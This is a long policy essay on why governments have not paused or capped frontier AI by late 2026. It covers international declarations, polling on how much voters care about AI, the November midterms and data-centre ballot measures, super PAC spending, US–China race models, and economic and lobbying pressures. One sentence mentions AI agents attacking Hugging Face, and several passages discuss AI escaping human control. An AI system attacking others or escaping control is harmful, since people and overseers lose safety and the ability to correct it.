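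The Holy See, which has observer status at the United Nations, has also called for a binding treaty on AI. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis urged states to adopt one that regulates both development and use. A treaty covering development could limit training, but he did not ask for a pause or a cap. Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser, went further by signing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which called for a conditional ban. Advisers can sign in their own names, so his signature does not make the ban the Holy See's position.

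### Whether any government in office backs a pause

Neither of the 2026 calls commits a government to a pause, a cap or a ban. The table shows who signed them at the outset and the positions on control or pace described above. A dash means the statements above include no such position.

| Government | Finnish–Norwegian call, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | Position on control or pace |
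|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Signed | Signed | Development at a pace that preserves control |
| Finland | Signed | Signed | An institution that convenes states at thresholds |
| Canada, Netherlands, Bahrain | Signed | Signed | – |
| Germany, Spain, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Signed | Not listed | – |
| European Commission | Signed | Not listed | Duties above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| France | Not listed | Signed | Independent evaluation and incident alerts |
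| Britain | Not listed | Took part, not listed as signing | Four safeguards; no support for Sobel's ban |
| Japan | Not listed | Took part, not listed as signing | Technical cooperation, with different national approaches |
| India, Russia | Not listed | Not listed | – |

Of these, Støre's remark comes closest to supporting a slowdown. A joint declaration is a poor guide to the strongest measure any one signatory would accept, because all the signatories have to agree on the text. Some of these governments may support stronger measures than those in the texts they signed, and one of the many United Nations members not listed in the table could have backed a pause in a speech or parliamentary answer at home. Campaigners could use the Finnish–Norwegian call to find out, by asking each signatory what its government would propose when the states convened at a threshold, and whether that would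 include stopping the developer.

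## Whether voters care enough to change elections

The governments that signed declarations on AI in the autumn of 2026 did not agree to a pause, although polls in several of their countries found more support for one than opposition. One possible reason is that very few people choose a candidate because of AI. An issue's salience is how much it affects a voter's choice, which is separate from the side the voter takes. Someone who wants a pause may still vote for a candidate who opposes one because they prefer that candidate's plan for wages or hospitals.

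### How a large majority can be worth no votes

In the Data for Progress poll, likely voters favoured the main proposals in the Sanders–Casar bill by 68% to 25%. In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 people divided the same way, 680 would support the proposals and 250 would oppose them. If 20 people on each side (an invented figure) would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who endorsed the bill would gain 20 votes and lose 20. The other 890 people with an opinion would vote on other issues, so the candidate would gain no net votes from the proposals' 43-point lead.

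More generally, the net gain from endorsing a measure is:

net gain = (F × f) − (O × o)

F and O are the shares of the electorate for and against the measure, and f and o are the fractions of each group who would switch candidates over it. Twenty people are about 3% of the supporters but 8% of the opponents, so the example assumes that opponents care more. With a split of 68 to 25, opponents need to be only 2.7 times as likely as supporters to switch to cancel out the majority. If 30 opponents and 20 supporters would switch, endorsing the bill costs the candidate ten votes in every thousand. If 2% of each group would switch, the candidate gains about 14 votes and loses five, for a net gain of about nine.

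Politicians can't observe f and o, so they guess. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Of these staff, 93% named inflation and 6% named AI or data centres. Staff who don't expect AI to be a top issue have little reason to advise a member of Congress to take a political risk for a pause. However, they answered three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and before most of the campaign.

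### Rating an issue and choosing one

Two polls of people who voted on 3 November seem to contradict each other. In CNN's voter poll, 23% called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said only 1% of voters had named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest figure for any option on his list (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

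Most of the difference between CNN's 23% and Cygnal's 1% comes from the kind of question. Voters who rate issues one at a time can call as many of them crucial as they like, but voters who must choose one can pick AI only if they pass over issues such as the cost of living. A voter who considers both prices and data centres crucial, but prices more so, counts towards CNN's 23% and not Cygnal's 1%. The two results are compatible if nearly everyone in the 23% cared more about something else.

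*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults taken in the last days before the election. In the poll, 42% of registered voters called limiting the construction of data centres very important or the most important issue. But when asked for the top issue in deciding their vote, 48% said the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which leaves at most 13% for AI and all other subjects combined.

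The 79,000 respondents to the voter poll that CNN used also had to choose among issues. The economy came first with 39%, followed by democracy with 32%, immigration with 14%, healthcare with 8%, foreign policy with 4% and crime with 3% (Portfolio's *Egyértelmű, miért bukott ekkorát Trump* (2026)). These figures add up to 100%, so AI was apparently not an option, and we can't tell from the poll how many voters would have picked it. CNN, CBS, ABC, NBC, Fox News and the Associated Press all shared this survey, by the firm SSRS, so their results can't be used to check one another (*2026 United States elections*).

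Rating questions also make almost every issue look important, so an issue's rank is more informative than its percentage. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters told Pew in October that the economy was very important to their vote. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, notes that AI came last among the rated factors in several NBC exit polls and tenth of 11 issues in a Gallup poll, ahead of only climate change. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that 29% in the Gallup poll called climate change extremely important to their vote, so at least 29% must have said the same about AI. The economy and healthcare tied for first, at 50% each.

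| Poll, 2026 | What voters did | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Voter poll, November | Rated each factor in their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 29 October–2 November | Rated the importance of limiting data centres | 42% very or most important |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Rated 11 issues | Tenth |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 29 October–2 November | Named their top issue | At most 13%, shared with all other minor issues |
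| New York Times/Siena, October | Named the most important issue for their vote | Under 1% |
| Cygnal, November | Named what drove their vote | 1% |
| Pew, July | Answered in their own words | Under 4% |

Open-ended questions are the hardest test for a new issue because nobody reminds respondents that it exists. Gallup has used one for decades to ask Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to talk about. AI is not on Pew's list of every answer that reached 4%, while 29% of voters named something economic.

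AI's salience may still be rising. In polls by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, the share of respondents who treated AI as a priority issue tripled from 7% to 21%. Navigator has often let people name several issues. Its *2024 Post-Election Survey* (2024), for example, asked voters for their three most important ones. If the AI figures come from a similar question, many people could have started naming AI as their third issue, which would not change the results of questions that allow only one answer.

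Candidates need to know how many people would have voted differently if the candidates' positions on AI had been different, and neither format measures that. Ratings probably overstate the number, because voters who chose a party for other reasons can still call AI crucial. Asking voters to choose one issue probably understates it, because people who care most about prices but see no difference between two candidates on them may decide on their next most important issue, which could be AI. Researchers could get a better estimate by asking voters to choose between pairs of invented candidates whose AI positions vary at random.

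### The results of 3 November

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. By the morning after the election, they had gained seven Senate seats and led the Republicans 54 to 44, with two seats still undecided (ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026)). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted by 50% to 45%. In Texas, James Talarico beat Ken Paxton by 55% to 43%.

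Voters had many reasons to back Democrats that had nothing to do with AI. In the shared voter poll, 43% said they had voted partly to oppose President Trump and 16% to support him, while 79% said inflation had caused them moderate or severe hardship (Adevărul's *Nota de plată a politicilor lui Trump* (2026)). CBS News (2026) attributes the Democratic victory to the economy, tariffs, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran, and does not mention AI. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections.

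AI was most prominent in the Senate race in Michigan. Before election day, the Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, called it the most important issue and linked it to jobs and affordability. He wanted a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). He beat Mike Rogers, so the new Senate will have at least one more supporter of a ban. But Rogers had also said that AI development must slow down, so neither major candidate wanted to speed it up. El-Sayed's win shows that a candidate who supports a ban can win a competitive state, but it does not show that the ban gained him votes.

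Curi named three other House candidates who could strengthen the AI safety movement in Congress. Manny Rutinel of Colorado had sponsored a broad state AI bill, Scott Wiener of California had written AI transparency legislation, and Matt Little of Minnesota wanted to ban data-centre construction nationally. None of these measures would pause frontier training, so the three races were poor tests of support for a pause.

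Opposing data centres was not always enough for Republicans to win. Paxton had promised to keep data centres off rural land in Texas, and lost by 12 points. The state's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, became more sceptical of them as the election approached and also lost. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, made a similar shift and won.

### The local votes on data centres

Forty-one local measures on data centres were on the ballot that day, and opponents of development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or expressed opposition to data centres, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of data centres and other developments, as Mills reports.

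These places are not representative of the country. Twenty-one of the 27 restrictive measures were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute, and communities that already have organised opponents are more likely to hold such votes. The measures also ranged from outright bans to zoning rules and approval requirements. Still, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School found little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. National polls show similar opposition. In one cited by EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

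Forty wins out of 41 are compatible with Cygnal's 1% because a ballot measure lets people vote on an issue separately from candidates. Someone who ranks data centres tenth out of 11 issues can vote against one without giving up a preferred candidate. In an election for office, the same person has to choose between the issue and the candidate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

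### What the AI super PACs spent and achieved

Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI policy. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wanted a single national framework in place of state laws. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave it about $25 million, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were also among its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, wanted transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on chips, and freedom for states to pass their own laws. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Neither network campaigned for a pause, so even a clear victory for Public First would have been a victory only for oversight.

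The news site The Intercept found from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely withdrew, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general-election races (HR NEWS (2026)). Late in October, Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash.

Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. It spent about $8.2 million against him, while Public First's network spent about $13.2 million for him. He lost in June by about four points to Micah Lasher, who also had the governor's endorsement and $10 million of help from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg. Bores believed the attacks had mainly drawn attention to AI. The race is weak evidence of whether voters punish or reward candidates for wanting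 AI regulation.

Curi noticed that the networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. Strategists who had raised money because of AI evidently expected other subjects to win more votes. That is a good sign that AI mattered little to voters, since the strategists had strong reason to find out what worked. For Leading the Future, it may also mean that a message in favour of AI would have hurt its candidates. The Intercept similarly concluded that the industry pulled back after the primaries once it understood how the public felt about data centres and AI.

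Other groups did try to make AI itself an issue. Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation, ran advertisements in four states about candidates' positions on AI and supported El-Sayed. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' record on AI in Michigan and three other states. Elon Musk spent over $400 million, far more than any of them. His money helped Republicans who lost Senate races in Ohio, Texas and Michigan, but voters had many opinions about Musk unrelated to AI.

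### Whether voters backed limits on frontier AI

Bernie Sanders has cited the local results as a reason for a national ban on data centres, and Yassamin Ansari responded to the election by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. The election supports Sanders's demand more strongly than hers. The Cato Institute describes the data-centre measures as the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot, but none of these measures limited AI training, and many of the voters' objections apply equally to data centres that aren't used for AI.

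Some evidence supports a broader reading. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win and says that groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). In July, Pew Research Center (2026) had found the parties about level on AI policy, with 22% agreeing with Democrats, 23% with Republicans and 51% with neither. Democrats may have gained their advantage during the campaign, but the polls are hard to compare because Pew asked about AI policy in general and surveyed the whole country. The exit poll's sponsor, the advocacy group Climate Power, also had an interest in the result.

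Voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor were also more likely to choose the Democrat in the races that the Cato Institute examined. The issue may have won votes for Democrats, or Democrats may just be more likely than Republicans to call any issue important, including AI. In Gallup's October poll, Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

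The better argument for the broader reading is that many voters see data centres as a symbol of AI. In the voter poll, 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi thought AI would hurt society. Persily thinks general anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When he told them that the centres also support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well enough. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard less about any one harm than about a world changing too fast for people to control.

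That feeling is closer to the case for slowing AI down than a complaint about water would be, but it doesn't amount to support for a limit on AI training. The fears that Mamo and Persily heard from young union members and students were about careers, and Cygnal (2026) had found in February that 62% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. A politician could respond to these fears with retraining or rules on layoffs. After the election, Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. Few people want to pause health insurance, so support for a crackdown on AI companies is better evidence that voters want oversight than that they want a halt.

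A small group of voters could still decide a close race. On the morning after the election, only dozens of votes separated the Senate candidates in Mississippi, so 1% of the electorate would have been enough to change the result there, though not in Texas. Supporters of a pause would need to show candidates in close races that some voters would switch sides over a pause, as single-issue groups have done on other subjects.

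Supporters of limits could also propose a ballot measure, which could pass even if voters care more about the cost of living than about AI. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, lets citizens propose laws for a statewide vote. A measure there to stop training above a stated level of compute would probably face a court challenge and heavy spending by the companies, but voters would be deciding on frontier AI rather than on data centers.

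## Rivalry between states as an explanation

A Congress elected on a promise to pause AI would soon hear that China would carry on. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have both used this argument against a slowdown. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- A lead in AI gives a country a decisive advantage over its rivals.
- A rival would not stop just because the leader did.
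- If both agreed to stop, neither could detect cheating by the other in time to respond.
- Therefore, a government that pauses loses.

Secret cheating matters only if the countries have agreed to pause together, so the case against pausing alone could be sound even if inspections worked perfectly.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

The best reason to expect a decisive lead is recursive self-improvement, since a small head start could grow quickly once AI systems did most AI research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the 18 months between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with half of the progress coming in the last three months. A rival that stayed six months behind would have made less than half of that progress when the leader completed it. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project,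 a forecasting group, not from a measurement.

So far, the American lead has been much less useful. Finke estimates it at about seven months, and it has given the United States no obvious power over China, which also has nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But new technology can make deterrence temporary, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025. A lead also helps only if people can control the systems, because a leader whose AI escapes control suffers along with everyone else.

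### Whether a rival would carry on

Chinese companies' plans are weak evidence that the Chinese government would carry on with AI development if the United States offered to stop too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. But this is one company's plan, made when nobody was requiring it to stop.

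Rivals have often agreed to limits. Besides the Cold War missile agreements, nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Gan notes that cooperation is easier when few countries are involved and they share a large stake in the outcome, both of which would be true of a pause between two AI powers. Fear also helps rivals agree. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. According to Finke, beliefs like his led states to accept international nuclear inspections that they might otherwise have rejected as an intrusion.

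Even if China carried on, the United States would not lose its lead immediately. In Gan's scenario, a follower that is six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted. The lead lasts longer than six months because some of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. In a simple version of Gan's model,

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

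where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. With no copying, the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. If copying supplies four-fifths of the progress, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2, so the same lead lasts a year. Nobody has measured that share for China. Gan took the twelve months from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to a share of 81%.

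If the United States had a lead of six or twelve months, it would still be ahead after a three-month pause, though it would have less time to respond to a later surprise. The premise that China would keep developing AI during a pause is therefore a much better argument against a long pause than a short one.

### Whether anyone would detect cheating in time

Scher and colleagues want an international agreement but concede that secret facilities may undermine it. They also worry about new kinds of AI that need far less computing power. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a new model may also learn things that its owner wants to keep secret. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security.

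Inspectors would not need to catch every violation, however. In Gan's example, a country caught cheating falls back into an open race and loses the gains from cooperation, so a 32% chance of detection within twelve months is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. Many governments would want better odds, but by Gan's formulas, a 90% chance would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

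The task also gets harder with time. If companies keep installing chips during the pause, a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. In Gan's main scenario, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The agreement is worth its monitoring costs for about 19 months. Halving those costs would extend this to about 32 months, but if they doubled, the agreement would never be worthwhile. A freeze on new chips would remove the cause of the problem, though inspectors would then have to check chip supplies as well.

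Gan assumed the monitoring costs and how much countries value survival and control, so these dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. In the same scenario, even if the follower cheated from the first day of a three-year pause and the leader never responded, the follower would overtake the leader only temporarily. The leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, a few months after the pause ended. Cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead was valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for an attack.

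### A game between two governments

Suppose two governments each choose between pausing and racing. Each gets 6 points if both pause and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If either races, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe in which both countries lose 100 points. The point values are invented, and the table shows one country's expected points.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
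|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 6 | 0 − 100p |
| Country races | 10 − 100p | 4 − 100p |

If the rival races, the country always does better to race too, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe either way and gains four points by racing. If the rival pauses, the country gets 6 for pausing and 10 − 100p for racing, so pausing is better once p exceeds 4%.

When the risk is below 4%, each country races whatever it expects the other to do. At 1%, each gets 3 points, although each would have got 6 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a pause usually have in mind. When the risk is above 4%, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. At 10%, each country gets 6 if both pause and −6 if both race, but a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

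Above 4%, the outcome depends on what each government believes about the other. If q is the probability that the rival will pause, pausing is better when

p × q > 4%

A government that sees a 5% risk of catastrophe needs to be more than 80% sure that its rival will pause before it agrees to do the same, but only 20% sure if it sees a 20% risk. Governments that fear a catastrophe more can therefore cooperate with less trust, and inspections help by making them more confident that their rivals will pause.

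A single sceptical government can prevent a joint pause. If the US government puts the risk from AI at 1%, it will race regardless of what China does. The Chinese government might put the risk at 20%, but it will race too if it knows the US government's view.

The game makes two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the risk by more than four percentage points, a country would do better to pause even if its rival raced. The second is that both governments prefer a joint pause to a joint race. A government that sees no danger and expects large economic gains might prefer the race, and would then have no reason to want an agreement even with a completely honest rival.

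### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues use a more detailed model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two countries, a leader and a follower, each choose whether to race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe, and pausing removes that risk. A country is more likely to win if it races while its rival pauses. It gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if anyone loses control. W measures how much winning matters, up to 1 when the winner takes all.

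They describe four possible "worlds", depending mainly on C and on how far ahead the leader is:

- **Preemption:** both race, because they fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both would pause if they expected the other to, as in the game above when p exceeds 4%.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause without needing to trust each other.

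If r is the risk from racing and L is the country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, pausing is the better reply to a pause when

C > W × (1 − e^(−B)) × L ÷ r − 1

and the better reply to racing when

C > (1 − r) × W × (e^B − 1) × L ÷ r − 1

B, the advantage from racing, is r divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race with r at 15% and uncertainty at 0.1, one of the paper's settings. The clear leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

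| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equals | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Clear leader | At any C | C above 1.4 |
| Clear follower | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Two equal countries therefore need trust to pause when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, meaning that losing control is 1.6 to 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. With a clear leader, both pause without trust once C exceeds 3.6. This gives some support to Amodei's view that a lead allows restraint. But when C is between 1.4 and 3.6, only the leader pauses.

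The model has important limits. It assumes that when both countries "pause", one of them still wins superintelligence safely, but a real pause could end with the safety problem unsolved. The countries choose only once, so the model does not cover secret cheating partway through an agreement. The 15% value for r is also the researchers' own estimate, drawn from surveys in which the typical estimate for human extinction is nearer 5%. With r at 5%, two equal countries would pause together only if C were above 2.9. The researchers add that more competitors would probably make a pause harder, and that a government facing an election may not act in its country's long-term interest.

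The preprint concludes that competition still dominates but that conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because concern about losing control has grown since 2023. Its evidence on governments is mixed. It cites President Biden's executive order on AI but not President Trump's decision to revoke it, and the institutes and declarations it mentions provide for oversight rather than a moratorium. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither fact makes the mathematics wrong, but the mathematics establishes that a pause can be rational under some assumptions, which governments may not share.

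### Whether the public accepts the race argument

In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute and YouGov put the "better us than China" argument to 1,118 Americans in five questions. A majority rejected it each time, according to Vox. In one question, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become even if American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed. The AI Policy Institute wants limits on AI, but later polls by other organisations have also found majorities for caution. In April 2026, most of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research preferred stricter rules even if they might give China the lead (Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Stricter rules are a milder measure than a limit on how powerful models can become.

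Many of these voters still want the United States to lead. In a March 2025 poll by the same firm, majorities supported both stricter rules at home and keeping America's lead. CBS News found in September 2026 that most Americans thought the country must develop AI faster than China but also wanted development to slow down. Both are possible if China slows down too, or if the United States is far enough ahead to give up part of its lead.

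In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too or not at all important. The share answering extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and ranged from 26% among adults under 30 to 56% among those 65 and over. The question did not cover what people would give up for a lead.

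Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12% thought the United States was. The evidence on frontier models suggests that the United States is ahead. People who believe China is ahead might oppose a joint pause because they think it would lock in a Chinese lead.

Support for caution can weaken when a poll asks people to accept the risk of falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans in Politico's September poll were split on whether slowing down was worth that risk, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. An older, undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50% but remained higher than support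 for rapid development, which rose from 19% to 33%.

In the same poll, 74% did not trust China's ruling party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. This distrust could weaken support for a joint pause, but it is an even stronger reason to oppose pausing alone and hoping that China follows. No pollster appears to have asked Americans to compare the two. An experiment could ask one random group about a pause by the United States alone, another about a pause that China also promised to observe, and a third about a joint pause with inspections. If support was much higher in the third group, fear of losing a race would explain much of the opposition. If support was similar in all three, opponents would probably have other reasons.

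### How much rivalry explains

Rivalry is a good explanation of why neither the United States nor China has paused alone. A country that stopped would probably lose ground within months, and it could not count on the other to follow. Being behind gives China a further reason to keep going. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the country that is behind is harder to persuade to stop.

Rivalry is a weaker explanation of why neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a joint pause, because the two governments still talk to each other. Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promoted the countries' AI dialogue while warning that the two should have no illusions about their differences (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). If both governments feared losing control of AI as much as losing the race, they would have good reason to use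 these talks to explore a joint pause, even if only to find out whether inspections could work.

Disbelief in the danger probably explains Washington's position better than rivalry does. The United States leads, and in the model a clear leader gains the most from a joint pause, which preserves its lead and removes the risk. But Trump denies that risk and expects enormous economic gains from AI, so a joint pause would look to him like giving up those gains for nothing. If he came to believe in the danger, rivalry would still make a pause difficult, but he would have a reason to negotiate one. China's leaders have said too little about the danger to show how much of their position comes from rivalry rather than disbelief or a desire for growth.

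The race argument does not apply directly to countries without frontier companies. Norway, Kenya and Singapore have no lead to lose, and a joint American and Chinese pause might help them catch up. Yet their governments have not called for one. Rivalry could still influence them indirectly. An American ally may prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, and any government may see little point in asking for a pause that both powers seem unlikely to accept. Neither reason would stop a government from supporting a joint pause in principle. Norway, for example, could say what pace of development would meet Prime Minister Støre's condition that people keep control.

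## Economic interests, lobbying and institutions as explanations

The British government has no lead over China to protect, yet it declined to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. Four other explanations for the lack of a pause or compute cap do not depend on a foreign rival: economies rely on AI spending, companies lobby against limits, laws and treaties are hard to pass, and experts disagree.

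### Economic dependence

If economic dependence were the main obstacle to compute limits or a pause, officials would cite growth as a reason to continue AI development, and their resistance would increase as AI spending rose. *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) reports that large American technology companies expected to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is roughly 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Ovide found that some economists credited AI spending with half or more of American growth in 2025, while others thought it had contributed very little.

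Much of the dispute over how much AI adds to GDP growth is about imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. When a company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million and GDP doesn't change. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1% without data centres and related technology (Lichtenberg, 2025). His calculation assumes the rest of the economy would have stayed the same, although some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone elsewhere. An analyst at the research firm Pantheon told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors supplied only 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

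In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen estimate AI's contribution to GDP growth after adjusting for imports, but warn that the result rests on strong assumptions. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimate for the first quarter of 2026 as 0.73 points of the 2.1% growth, or about a third. Axios adds that net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points, so the contribution would have looked like almost 1.2 points without the adjustment.

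Share prices create a second kind of dependence, because people spend more when their shares gain value. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites an estimate that rising wealth produced about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025. Only part of that wealth came from AI, but CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* reports that Bank of America expected technology companies to supply half of the next year's earnings growth in the S&P 500.

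On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay on a proposed slowdown, an index of chip companies fell 5.9% and an index of software companies rose 3.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). The S&P 500 fell only 0.5%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026). Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all rose that morning. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, that such companies could stop building data centres and profit from those they had. Zuckerberg still opposed a coordinated slowdown, so Meta's share price is weak evidence of his reasons.

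The fall was modest by the year's standards. Reuters' *Chip slump erases $1.3tr in stock value* (2026) reports that the chip index dropped 10.3% on one day in June, after a weak report from the chipmaker Broadcom. Rising oil prices and interest rates also worried investors on 14 September, and a week later the Nasdaq closed at a record, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat* (2026).

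But investors may not have expected a real slowdown. Luria noted that no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training. If the essay caused all of that day's fall by raising the perceived chance of a binding slowdown by ten percentage points (an invented figure), the slowdown itself would lower the S&P 500 by about 5%, or roughly $3 trillion, and the chip index by 59%. Trump's fear of rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" is therefore plausible for a strict limit.

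His remark is good evidence that money matters to the American government now. Economic dependence explains less about 2023, when governments also ignored the request for a six-month pause, even though the investment boom had barely begun. Dependence could become a weaker objection to a pause if the boom ended without one. CBS News reports that the consultancy Capital Economics expects an AI bubble to burst in 2027. A pause would cost less if shares were going to fall anyway, but a government that paused just before a crash would be blamed for it.

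### Lobbying

Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Technology companies spend $700 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which is $130 million in less than two hours, so they could easily afford more lobbying.

Lobbying totals do not measure opposition to limits. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counts $41.8 million spent by 11 companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026, some of it on unrelated subjects such as child safety. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent quarterly records of $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million from July to September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).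 Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, which Anthropic wants to tighten and which reduce Nvidia's sales. Among other subjects, OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information, a protection that a coordinated slowdown might need.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic has drafted a regulatory bill. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that lobbying disclosures do not show which side a company took on each provision or whether its spending changed a decision.

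Tech executives' access to the White House may matter more than their money. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council. Issue One, which campaigns against corporate influence, says that the White House spared Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a July Senate hearing on child safety.

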